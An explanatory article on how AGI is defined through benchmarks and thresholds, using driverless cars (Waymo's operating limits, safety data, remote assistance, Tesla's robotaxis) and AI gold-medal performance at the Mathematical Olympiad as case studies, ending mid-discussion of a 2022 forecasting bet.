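# Defining AGI by Benchmarks: Self-Driving, the Mathematical Olympiad and the Choice of Threshold

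## What is an operational definition of AGI, and why do forecasts need one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence (AI) as broadly capable as a person. A chess program can only play chess, but an AGI could do most of the things people use their minds for. Several companies are trying to build one, and forecasters publish estimates, called "timelines", of when somebody will succeed. To check a timeline against events, we need a test for whether AGI has arrived. Some proposed tests are a single hard task, such as driving wherever a person can drive, or scoring high enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Others require human-level performance across a wide range of tasks or jobs.

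Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can differ by decades depending on how the forecaster defines it. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on everything that will happen in the next ten years, including which products will be on sale and which jobs will disappear. Ana calls a system AGI if it can make a fair attempt at most written tasks, so she thinks AGI is already here. Ben reserves the term for a machine that could do every job on Earth, so he predicts a year late in the century.

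In 2022 some people held that Gato, a DeepMind system that could play video games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, was already a general intelligence. Others held that no machine would ever be a general intelligence, even if it did everything a person can do. People still disagreed in September 2026, when Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while by other definitions current systems still lack essential faculties.

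Differences in definition don't explain all of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisations, still reach very different conclusions about timing. But until two forecasters use the same definition, nobody can tell how much of the gap between their dates comes from different expectations about AI progress.

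### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, made the first known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races. The paper applied it to systems that at least match the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Its examples were running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Such a system did not have to be conscious, as long as it could take a person's place in the task.

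The term spread by another route. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates this to about 2002, while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates it to 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Goertzel accepted the name without much enthusiasm and still considers "general" one of its weak points, because any real system will handle some kinds of problem better than others.

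The term "AGI" caught on partly because some researchers were frustrated that their field, after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, seemed to have narrowed to mastering one game at a time. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Scientific American interviewed for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), describes the term as an attempt to get back to the field's original goal.

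The meaning of AGI then drifted. One early test, which many credit to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots turned out to be bad at handling objects, and according to Mitchell, the common definitions dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reports that the definition narrowed further, to most of the "economically valuable" part of that computer work. Forecasts of AGI made in 2000 and 2025 may therefore be about very different things.

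### From a word to a test

An operational definition states a test that observers can apply and whose result they can agree on, without first having to agree on what intelligence is. Alan Turing offered one in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge, conversing by text, has to tell a machine from a human. Without such a test, people repeat the same arguments without settling them. In 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote that the language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Scientific American noted that such announcements are hard to interpret because experts hold different ideas of what AGI is.

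Metaculus, a site where members of the public forecast events, requires every question to have resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how and when the question is settled. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a "clairvoyance test" from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and tell you definitively whether the event happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because nobody has specified how to tell one sort of goal from the other. "Will AGI arrive by 2040?" also fails, because it doesn't specify what counts as AGI. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, lists "AGI" as an example of an ambiguous term.

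Plainer words can be ambiguous too. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The driverless-taxi company could be said to expand when it issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these events may be months apart.

If a prediction has no criteria for whether it came true, it can never be clearly wrong, and the forecaster can't build a track record. When the AI company Anthropic publicly predicted "powerful AI", Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make the prediction more precise before anyone could show it to be true or false.

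Nobody can measure AGI directly, so the criteria have to name a proxy, a measurable achievement that stands for the capability. Even precise criteria can therefore give the wrong answer about whether AGI has arrived. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a similar problem with a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came.

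### What a pass would show

Passing a test is a necessary condition for AGI if every AGI would pass it. Failing such a test rules a system out, but passing it is not enough to show that the system is AGI. Burnell and colleagues treat human-level performance in ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, as a necessary condition. In their view, a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Even if a system outscored 99% of a human sample on all ten, they would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusion.

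A test is a sufficient condition for AGI if only an AGI could pass it. A pass would then prove that a system is an AGI, but a failure would leave the question open. Most benchmarks are neither necessary nor sufficient conditions but indicators, which an AGI is more likely to pass than a lesser system is. Passing one only raises the probability that a system is an AGI.

Passing a test is stronger evidence that a system is an AGI when lesser systems rarely pass it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is an AGI, that an AGI would pass a certain exam 90% of the time, and that a lesser system would pass 30% of the time. Out of 100 such systems, 9 would be AGIs that passed (10 × 0.9) and 27 would be lesser systems that passed (90 × 0.3). If the new system passes, the chance that it is an AGI rises from 10% to 9 in 36, or 25%, which is still too low to justify announcing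 that AGI has arrived.

This also affects what a forecast of the test can say about the date of AGI. Suppose somebody runs the test as soon as a system could pass it. If passing is necessary for AGI, then AGI can arrive no earlier than the first pass. If passing is sufficient, AGI can arrive no later than the first pass. If the test is only an indicator, AGI could arrive before or after the first pass.

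A test for AGI can produce false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a pass by something that isn't an AGI. A pocket calculator would pass a test of multiplication, for example, although it is, as Musser puts it, superhuman but narrow. A false negative is a failure by something that has general intelligence. Most adults would fail at the IMO, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

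Exams for humans are especially prone to false positives when machines take them. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so an examiner can infer a person's broader ability from a short test. Mitchell warns that this inference doesn't carry over to machines. A machine that scores well on the bar exam may be unable to do what a person with the same score could do.

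### Truck AGI, IMO AGI and the rest

In 2022 a contributor to an online forum on AI and reasoning proposed giving each test of AGI its own label, so that people would know which one they were arguing about. A "Truck AGI" could drive a truck from the East Coast of the United States to the West Coast. An "IMO AGI" could pass the IMO Grand Challenge by winning a gold medal at the Olympiad. A "Book AGI" could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a bestseller. The list went down to "Nano AGI", which only has to beat chance on a multiple-choice test from the internet, and included "Impossible AGI" for people who would never accept any machine as AGI. The labels distinguish abilities that the term "AGI" alone does not. For example, AI has since reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad, while driverless vehicles still work only in chosen areas.

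The proposal grew out of a search for one test that would be both necessary and sufficient. A professor had suggested testing whether an AI could replace people in more than half of all jobs. The contributor replied that no human could do half of all jobs, so passing the test would require abilities well beyond human level. One reader disagreed, confident of being able to do more than half with about three weeks of training for each, because so many jobs resemble those of cashiers or assembly-line workers. Another answered that it depends on whether one counts the jobs that half of all workers hold or half of the occupations in an official classification.

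The contributor's broader complaint was that most living humans would fail almost every test on the list except Turing's. This is a little overstated, since most adults would beat chance on a multiple-choice test, but it is a reason not to define human-level intelligence by the harder tests. It is a much weaker objection to using them as forecasting questions, because an Olympiad gold can be an informative milestone for machines even though very few people could win one.

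### The choices inside a threshold

A label such as "AGI" leaves a lot open, including the threshold, which is the level of performance at which a test counts as passed. Setting a threshold takes more decisions than one might expect, even for a modest claim such as that an AI can do an accountant's work.

Anyone who defines AGI by comparing AI with humans has to choose which humans. Among the definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect, some use a typical human, some a well-educated adult and some the best professionals in each field. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and report what share of them the system beats. "Human level" could then mean beating half of the sample or nearly all of it.

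A definition must also settle how much work the system has to be able to do. OpenAI's charter speaks of "most economically valuable work", which, as Sarma and colleagues note, leaves open both which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects other attempts. A Google DeepMind scheme from 2023 separates performance (how well a system does a task, compared with people) from generality (the range of tasks on which it does that well), but Scientific American observed that it didn't specify which tasks or how many. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus required success on at least three of five proposed tasks, so no single task is necessary. Requiring every task carries a different risk. *Best practices for question writing* contrasts automating 100% of jobs with automating 99.999%. The two dates could be far apart, because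 a few unusual jobs, such as underwater basket weaving, might be hard to automate for uninteresting reasons.

A definition of AGI can easily overlook reliability. Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can produce wildly different results when it repeats the same task. An accountant who got one set of books in ten wrong would soon lose their job, even though a score of 90% looks excellent on many benchmarks. Scores also depend on whether the test counts the first answer or the best of several.

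The help an AI receives also affects what a test measures. If it can search the web during a history test, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues propose judging the whole system, including its built-in tools, and giving the human sample the same tools. They acknowledge an awkward result, which is that the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on its "harness", the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The amount of money spent running the system matters too. Science News reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model attempted the visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI for about $30 each in an efficient mode and about $3,000 each in a less efficient one. An AI that could do an accountant's work at a hundred times the human wage would demonstrate the capability without putting accountants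 out of work.

Marcus asks for a single system because separate programs for tax, payroll and audits might together cover accounting without any of them being general. The distinction between one system and several has become less clear, since language models can now call on other programs for tasks they do poorly.

Finally, an AI that could replace an accountant may exist in a laboratory long before anyone uses it for accounting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when society measurably changes. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) makes a related distinction between human-level AI, which it sets out to define, and AI that is economically valuable or operates at the level of a whole economy.

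### What "AGI in two years" means

Two forecasters who settle all of this can still misunderstand each other, because a careful forecast spreads probability over many dates, and a single year only summarises it. The usual summary is the median, the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short post from April 2026, guesses that most people mean the median, but that some mean another percentile and others may mean an average. A plain average is undefined if the forecaster allows any chance that AGI never arrives, since "never" has no date to average. Averaging over only the cases where AGI does arrive avoids this problem. One reader replied that they usually think of the mode, the single most likely date, which tends to make timelines look shorter.

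The mode, median and mean of a single forecast can be years apart, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in year 2, 15% in each of years 5, 8 and 20, and 10% in year 40, with 20% left for never. The mode is two years. The median is eight years, because the cumulative probability rises from 40% in year 5 to 55% in year 8. The mean, counting only the cases where AGI arrives, is nearly twelve years. A forecaster who gave "never" more than half of the probability would have no median date.

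In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct several newspaper articles about its revised forecasts. Some of the articles had compared the group's old most likely year with a newer median, so part of the delay they reported came from switching statistics.

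AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reducing a forecast to the year by which the probability reaches 50%. It suggests giving at least two points, such as the years by which experts put the chance at 20% and at 80%, so that readers can see how wide the uncertainty is.

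## Can AI drive anywhere a person can?

Most adults can learn to drive in a few months, and someone who learned in Phoenix can drive a rented car through Boston in the rain without retraining. A machine that could do the same would have to handle a huge variety of places and events, so "Truck AGI" could seem a sensible test for AGI in 2022. By late 2026 driverless taxis were completing hundreds of thousands of trips a week in American cities, but no company offered a vehicle that could drive everywhere a person can.

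### Level 4 and Level 5

Engineers sort driving systems into six levels using J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with help from warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the person watches the road the whole time. The version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that customers use in their own cars is Level 2. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but somebody in the driver's seat has to take over when the car signals.

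The blogger Motorhead (2026) explains in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that a Level 4 system must perform the entire driving task without relying on a human, including coming to a safe stop when it can't continue. It only has to do this inside a defined domain, such as certain streets in dry weather.

Level 5 has no such domain, so a Level 5 car could drive on any road, at any hour and in any weather that a typically skilled human driver could manage. It is still allowed to stop in a white-out or on a flooded road, because a person would have to stop too.

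The levels describe how much a system depends on people, and they are a poor guide to how well it drives. A shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace can be Level 4, and so can a taxi that drives itself around most of Los Angeles. A forecast that "Level 4 will arrive by 2030" therefore means very little unless the forecaster specifies where, at what times and in what weather the system will be able to drive.

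### The operational design domain

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of geographic areas, road types, speeds, weather conditions and times of day that engineers built it to handle. In California, a company must specify this domain when it applies for a permit. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026), written for the state's Public Utilities Commission, explains that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may operate in that domain, and that the company needs the department's approval to expand it. The Commission separately reviews the company's plan for keeping passengers safe.

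European rules work similarly. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the weather limits are among the things EU regulators approve, and that a vehicle reaching the edge of its domain must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", usually by finding somewhere safe to stop.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, sets out a very broad domain for its cars in its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain*. The domain covers freeways, city streets, rural roads, car parks and driveways, at every speed limit and hour of the day, and in all rain and fog. The main exception is widespread snow or ice on the road, in which Waymo does not "at this time" allow driverless operation. The domain is also limited to a mapped area, within which Waymo reserves the right to restrict its cars further at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather.

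According to Huneycutt, the area of California where Waymo was approved to drive in December 2022 was San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and further areas of northern and southern California in November 2025. The Commission cleared passenger service in the November areas on 14 August 2026, nearly nine months after the DMV approved them. So some of the delay in reaching new places comes from waiting for regulators, and the map reflects where Waymo has permission to drive more than the limits of its software.

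### What happened in November 2026

A few months later, the filed domain no longer matched Waymo's service. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November because the cars kept entering work zones with workers present.

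Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May after similar incidents. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it filed a recall in June that described more than a dozen intrusions into closed freeway work zones. It resumed freeway rides at the end of July. After the November order, Waymo suspended them in all its markets, including those outside California's authority. The DMV will lift the restriction only when Waymo shows that its fix works, and the agency has given no date.

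*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 18 November that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. Five days later, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company paused rides across the Bay Area before the storms forecast for Thanksgiving had arrived. Evidently, "all rain" in a filing doesn't mean service in all rain. Even a Level 5 car would not be expected to drive through a flood, but most people who reach a flooded road turn round before they block the street.

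### Cities, rides and snow

Sources differ on how many cities Waymo serves. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gave 14 at the start of September. In mid-November, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas, five of which had offered freeway service, while *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gave 15 cities. The differences probably come from how neighbouring cities and places where only invited riders can book were counted.

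The number of rides is less ambiguous. Waymo had completed over 20 million trips by August 2026, according to its *Servus München* (2026), which announced a service planned for Munich in late 2027. California publishes its own figures, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than in September 2025. Nearly half of the miles Waymo drove in the state that quarter were driven without a passenger.

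Of Waymo's new cities, Denver is the most relevant to the snow limit. Waymo opened there on 1 September, at first to selected users of its app (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). According to TNW, Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously the coldest city on Waymo's map, averages under five. The company didn't tell reporters whether its cars would carry passengers in the snow. In October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could now book a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, but it did not list Denver.

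Waymo has been preparing for winter for years. *Creating an all-weather Driver*, which Waymo published in October 2025, describes tens of thousands of miles of snowy driving in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The software learns to tell snow, slush and ice from bare road, and the car slows down and brakes differently when it detects less grip. Engineers also practise skids on closed courses and in simulation. All of this is testing, though, and as of early December 2026 there is no report that Waymo has lifted the limit on driverless service in widespread snow or ice. It could still do so before spring with a cautious launch in Denver.

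### What the people outside the car do

When the software in one of Waymo's driverless taxis can't determine how to proceed, for example because cones partly block a lane, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks through the car's cameras and answers it or suggests a path. The software still steers and brakes. SAE's standard calls this remote assistance and distinguishes it from remote driving, in which a distant person operates the steering, brakes and accelerator. Motorhead looked through more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, have filed since 2021 and found none that described a remote operator driving at the time of a crash.

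Hubbard's figures show how often Waymo needs this help. In the third quarter of 2026 its California cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles. That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or one about every 205 miles, and it works out at roughly four for every 100 rides. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter. (A car that gets advice without stopping may not show up in these numbers.)

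One stop every 205 miles is a very small burden for the business. Over the quarter, the stops averaged about 73 an hour across the whole state. If each took five minutes, which is a plausible assumption but not a reported figure, about six workers would be busy at any moment. Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, needed help far more often. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Cruise staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. One stop every 205 miles is less impressive as evidence of independent driving, because an average American drives that far in under a week, and hardly any adult has to phone someone every week for advice on how to get past an obstacle.

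### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla started driverless service later. It began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front seat to monitor the car, and started removing these monitors on 22 January 2026. Motorhead, a persistent critic of the company, calculates that the fully driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September.

American operators must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Motorhead counts 24 crashes of Tesla's driverless taxis in those reports: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Another 19 had occurred with a monitor aboard. A remote worker was driving the car in five of the 43 crashes, and had taken over in four of those five after the car stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. Tesla still reported its automated system as engaged in all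 five.

Tesla's 24 crashes in 2 million miles is about 12 per million, while Hubbard gives 6.0 collisions per million miles for Waymo in California. The figures come from different reporting schemes and different cities, and Tesla's sample is small, so the comparison is only suggestive. The count also doesn't establish the claim in Motorhead's title that Tesla's taxis are less safe than human drivers, because federal rules require companies to report bumps so minor that a person would never call the police about them. A fair comparison with human drivers has to leave out these bumps or estimate how many of them people have.

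The remote driving matters more for the AGI question. When a person steers a taxi out of trouble from a distance, that person is driving it. This may be a sensible way to run a taxi business, but those miles are no evidence that AI can drive.

### Are driverless cars safer than people?

There is now a lot of data on Waymo. The basic method is to count crashes of a certain severity, divide by the miles the cars drove with no human driver, and compare the result with the rate for people driving in the same areas over the same period. The human rate comes from police and traffic records, and researchers have to adjust it for unreported crashes and for differences in roads and vehicles.

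The best-known peer-reviewed study, published in 2025 by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers, 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. An earlier paper by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

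Waymo has since extended the comparison to more than 270 million miles driven through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers, or one every 260,000 miles. The totals include crashes that were someone else's fault.

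Researchers outside Waymo have also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites a 2026 analysis by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. In that analysis, driverless Waymos were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

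Most operators don't publish their mileage, so Jang compared the kinds of crash that driverless cars and people have, using a language model to sort the companies' written accounts. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, people are equally often the driver in front and the driver behind, while driverless cars hit somebody from behind only about 12 times for every 100 times somebody hit them. Driverless cars also had a smaller share of crashes involving a single vehicle, such as running into a pole. The comparison can't show how often driverless cars crash, but it suggests that they are good at monitoring the car ahead.

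The headline percentages overstate how well driverless cars drive, for several reasons. One is that many of the cars are empty. Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes, and an empty car has no driver or passenger to injure. In the more severe crashes Jang examined, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving human-driven ones. The driverless figure is 44% when only cars with a passenger are counted, so empty seats account for about two-fifths of the gap. Fewer injuries are good whatever the reason, but injuries avoided because a car was empty aren't evidence of better driving. Teoh and colleagues' 68% may be the better measure of driving, since a crash can be reportable without anyone being hurt.

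The data also come from favourable conditions. Waymo compares its cars with people on surface streets, which leaves out the freeways where it had problems this year. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts say the cars' use of pre-mapped urban roads limits the results. The company can also keep its cars off the road when a storm is coming, while many human drivers go out anyway. Matching by city and year doesn't fully remove that advantage. Deaths are also still too rare to draw strong conclusions about them from these mileages.

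None of this is likely to erase a reduction of 68%, let alone 82%. Waymo's cars, with remote help, seem to crash less than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. We can't yet say the same for freeways or for Tesla.

### Is a safer driver as good a driver?

People who think AI has more or less mastered driving rely heavily on these numbers. If driving well means arriving without hurting anybody, Waymo does it better than the average person, who is sometimes drunk, tired, angry or looking at a phone. They argue that the company's caution and slow regulators limit where Waymo operates more than any missing ability does. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable to new environments" and checks it thoroughly in each new area before removing the driver. Its growth from five cities to well over ten in less than a year supports this view.

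Sceptics reply that crash rates measure the wrong thing, because a car that never left its parking space would have a perfect safety record. They would instead measure competence, the share of trips a person could make that the car could make too. Waymo does badly on that measure because it can't take you to most of the country, or anywhere in heavy snow. Its safety record also reflects help from remote workers. Nobody has published crash rates for Waymos without that help, so nobody outside the company knows how safe the cars would be on their own.

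The sceptics also ask why Alphabet, which has the money and would gain an enormous market, doesn't release the software everywhere at once if it can already drive anywhere. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024 after spending billions of dollars, which it would hardly have done if the problem had looked nearly solved. Defenders can answer that even a very capable system would spread slowly, because one bad crash could close a company, as one that injured a pedestrian in 2023 nearly closed Cruise. That's a reasonable answer to the argument from slow expansion, but a weaker one to the construction-zone failures, because Waymo's cars still drove into the zones after the company had months and a recall to fix the known problem.

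Some failures never appear in crash statistics. San Diego's transit agency opposed Waymo's expansion partly because stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Huneycutt's office ruled that the objection was outside the scope of its review, without deciding whether it was valid. In the November flood, the cars likewise drove worse than a person would, regardless of whether anyone was hurt.

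The Level 5 standard allows for the limits of human drivers by asking only for what a typically skilled driver could do in the same region. Plenty of people avoid motorways or stay home when it snows, and somebody from Ohio might do poorly on their first day in Mumbai. If AGI only has to match an ordinary person, it seems unfair to demand that it handle every road on Earth. But Level 5 still includes winter driving in places like Denver, where millions of ordinary people drive to work in January.

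The two sides mostly agree about the facts but disagree about the threshold. For a city deciding whether to license robotaxis, the relevant measure is the crash rate within the domain. But a test of general intelligence is supposed to measure how well a system copes with situations nobody prepared it for, so there the sceptics have the better case. A driving record from a chosen domain, with a person available for unusual cases, leaves out much of what made driving attractive as a test.

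### What people predicted

In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anybody touching the controls. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Both predictions were specific enough to check, and both were wrong. Tesla made no coast-to-coast demonstration in 2017, and it didn't carry passengers without a safety monitor until 2026, with far fewer than a million cars.

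The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, made more cautious predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of technologies with the earliest year in which each might appear. He wrote that a driverless taxi service in a major American city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours, would come no earlier than 2021, and a wider service in ten major cities no earlier than 2025. Taxis with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, even within a restricted part of one city, would come no earlier than 2032.

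The ten-city forecast looks excellent. CBS News listed five Waymo cities around November 2025, and there were 14 by the following September. The 2032 forecast looks much too pessimistic, because Waymo's passengers can already choose their pick-up and drop-off points within its service area, and change both as they go. But Brooks has since stressed how much these services rely on remote human help, and the forecast could still come true if "driverless" means without that help. Brooks specified details as fine as pick-up points and weather, but not whether remote help was allowed, and that now determines whether the 2032 forecast was wrong by six years or more.

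### Five thresholds for self-driving

The table applies five possible definitions of self-driving to the same record. The date for paid rides is when Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public, although a small group had used it earlier. The city count includes places where Waymo was still admitting riders gradually. The safety date comes from the 56.7-million-mile study, because the 7.1-million-mile paper had too few miles to draw a conclusion about serious injuries. A forecaster who accepted the earlier paper's result for all injuries would use 2024 instead.

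| Threshold | Date met | Why |
|---|---|---|
| First driverless paid ride open to the public | October 2020 | Waymo, in Phoenix |
| Driverless service in ten cities | Between November 2025 and September 2026 | Waymo went from five cities to 14 |
| Safer than human drivers within its domain | 2025, on surface streets only | Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles, with remote help |
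| Driverless service in widespread snow and ice | Not met | Waymo's California domain excludes it, and no report describes a change this winter |
| Anywhere a person could drive, without remote help | Not met | No Level 5 vehicle exists; Waymo's cars stop for help about every 205 miles in California |

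## What did an Olympiad gold medal show about AI?

Driverless taxis have spread from city to city without meeting the broadest definitions of self-driving, whereas AI went from silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 to perfect scores by several models in 2026. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, which is roughly what the forum label "IMO AGI" called for.

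### How the contest works

Students have competed at the IMO since 1959. Each country sends up to six, all under 20, and they work alone. According to Marcus in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, 630 contestants from 110 countries took part in 2025. On each of two days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems using only pen and paper. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Each is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

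Olympiad answers have to be proofs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says that a student who finds the right number without proving it gets at most one point. Problems 1 and 4 are usually the easiest. Problems 3 and 6 are the hardest, and some of them are difficult even for professional mathematicians.

About 8% of contestants win gold, so the cutoff depends on how well the students did that year. It was 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2026, so a score of 30 would have won gold in 2026 but not in 2025. Adjusting the cutoff is fair to students because it makes up for a hard paper, but it works less well as a threshold for AI systems, which find different problems difficult. If a paper is hard for teenagers and easy for an AI, the AI can win gold without being any better than it was the year before.

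Nobody designed the contest for machines, either. The IMO's regulations list its aims as finding and encouraging gifted young people, building friendships between mathematicians of different countries, and promoting mathematics.

### The IMO Grand Challenge

Researchers who work on computer-checked mathematics proposed the IMO Grand Challenge to turn "can an AI win gold?" into a question with a definite answer. Under its draft rules, the AI would receive the problems in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and would have to write its proofs in Lean too. Each proof had to be checkable within ten minutes, about as long as a human judge spends on a student's solution. There was no partial credit, which made the challenge stricter than the real contest.

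The AI would have the same four and a half hours for each set of three problems. It could use any amount of computing power but not the internet. Its developers would also have to release it as open source, in a form others could easily run, before the first day of the contest.

Google's and OpenAI's 2025 gold medals did not meet these rules. In *gdm claims gold medal*, a discussion among Lean users, Thaman (2025) said Google's model failed two of the four criteria because it was proprietary and did not use Lean. Another user suggested relaxing the criteria, since the IMO had certified Google's proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, replied that the intent had been "absolutely to demand" both open-source methods and proof-checking software.

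Harmonic, a company whose model writes formal proofs, came closer on the second point by solving five of the 2025 problems in Lean. But when Meiburg (2025) shared the announcement in *Harmonic*, another Lean user asked whether the AI had received the problems with the answers already filled in. If so, the AI only had to prove the answers, without first having to find them as the students did.

The Grand Challenge tested mathematical ability but also required openness, so a company that keeps its model secret fails however good the model is at mathematics. The forecasting question about North Korea had a similar problem, since it resolved as "no" even though the missile flew. A forecaster who wants to know what AI can do should leave out the openness rule, as one of the parties to the best-known bet on the subject did.

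### A bet at 8% against 16%

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky study the risks of advanced AI, and they have long disagreed about how suddenly it will become powerful. In November 2021 they looked for something they would predict differently and could check soon, and they settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Christiano wrote up the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

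Christiano and Yudkowsky each estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold, under the Grand Challenge's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano said 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Yudkowsky noticed the open-source rule but called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and bet on whether the technical capability would exist.

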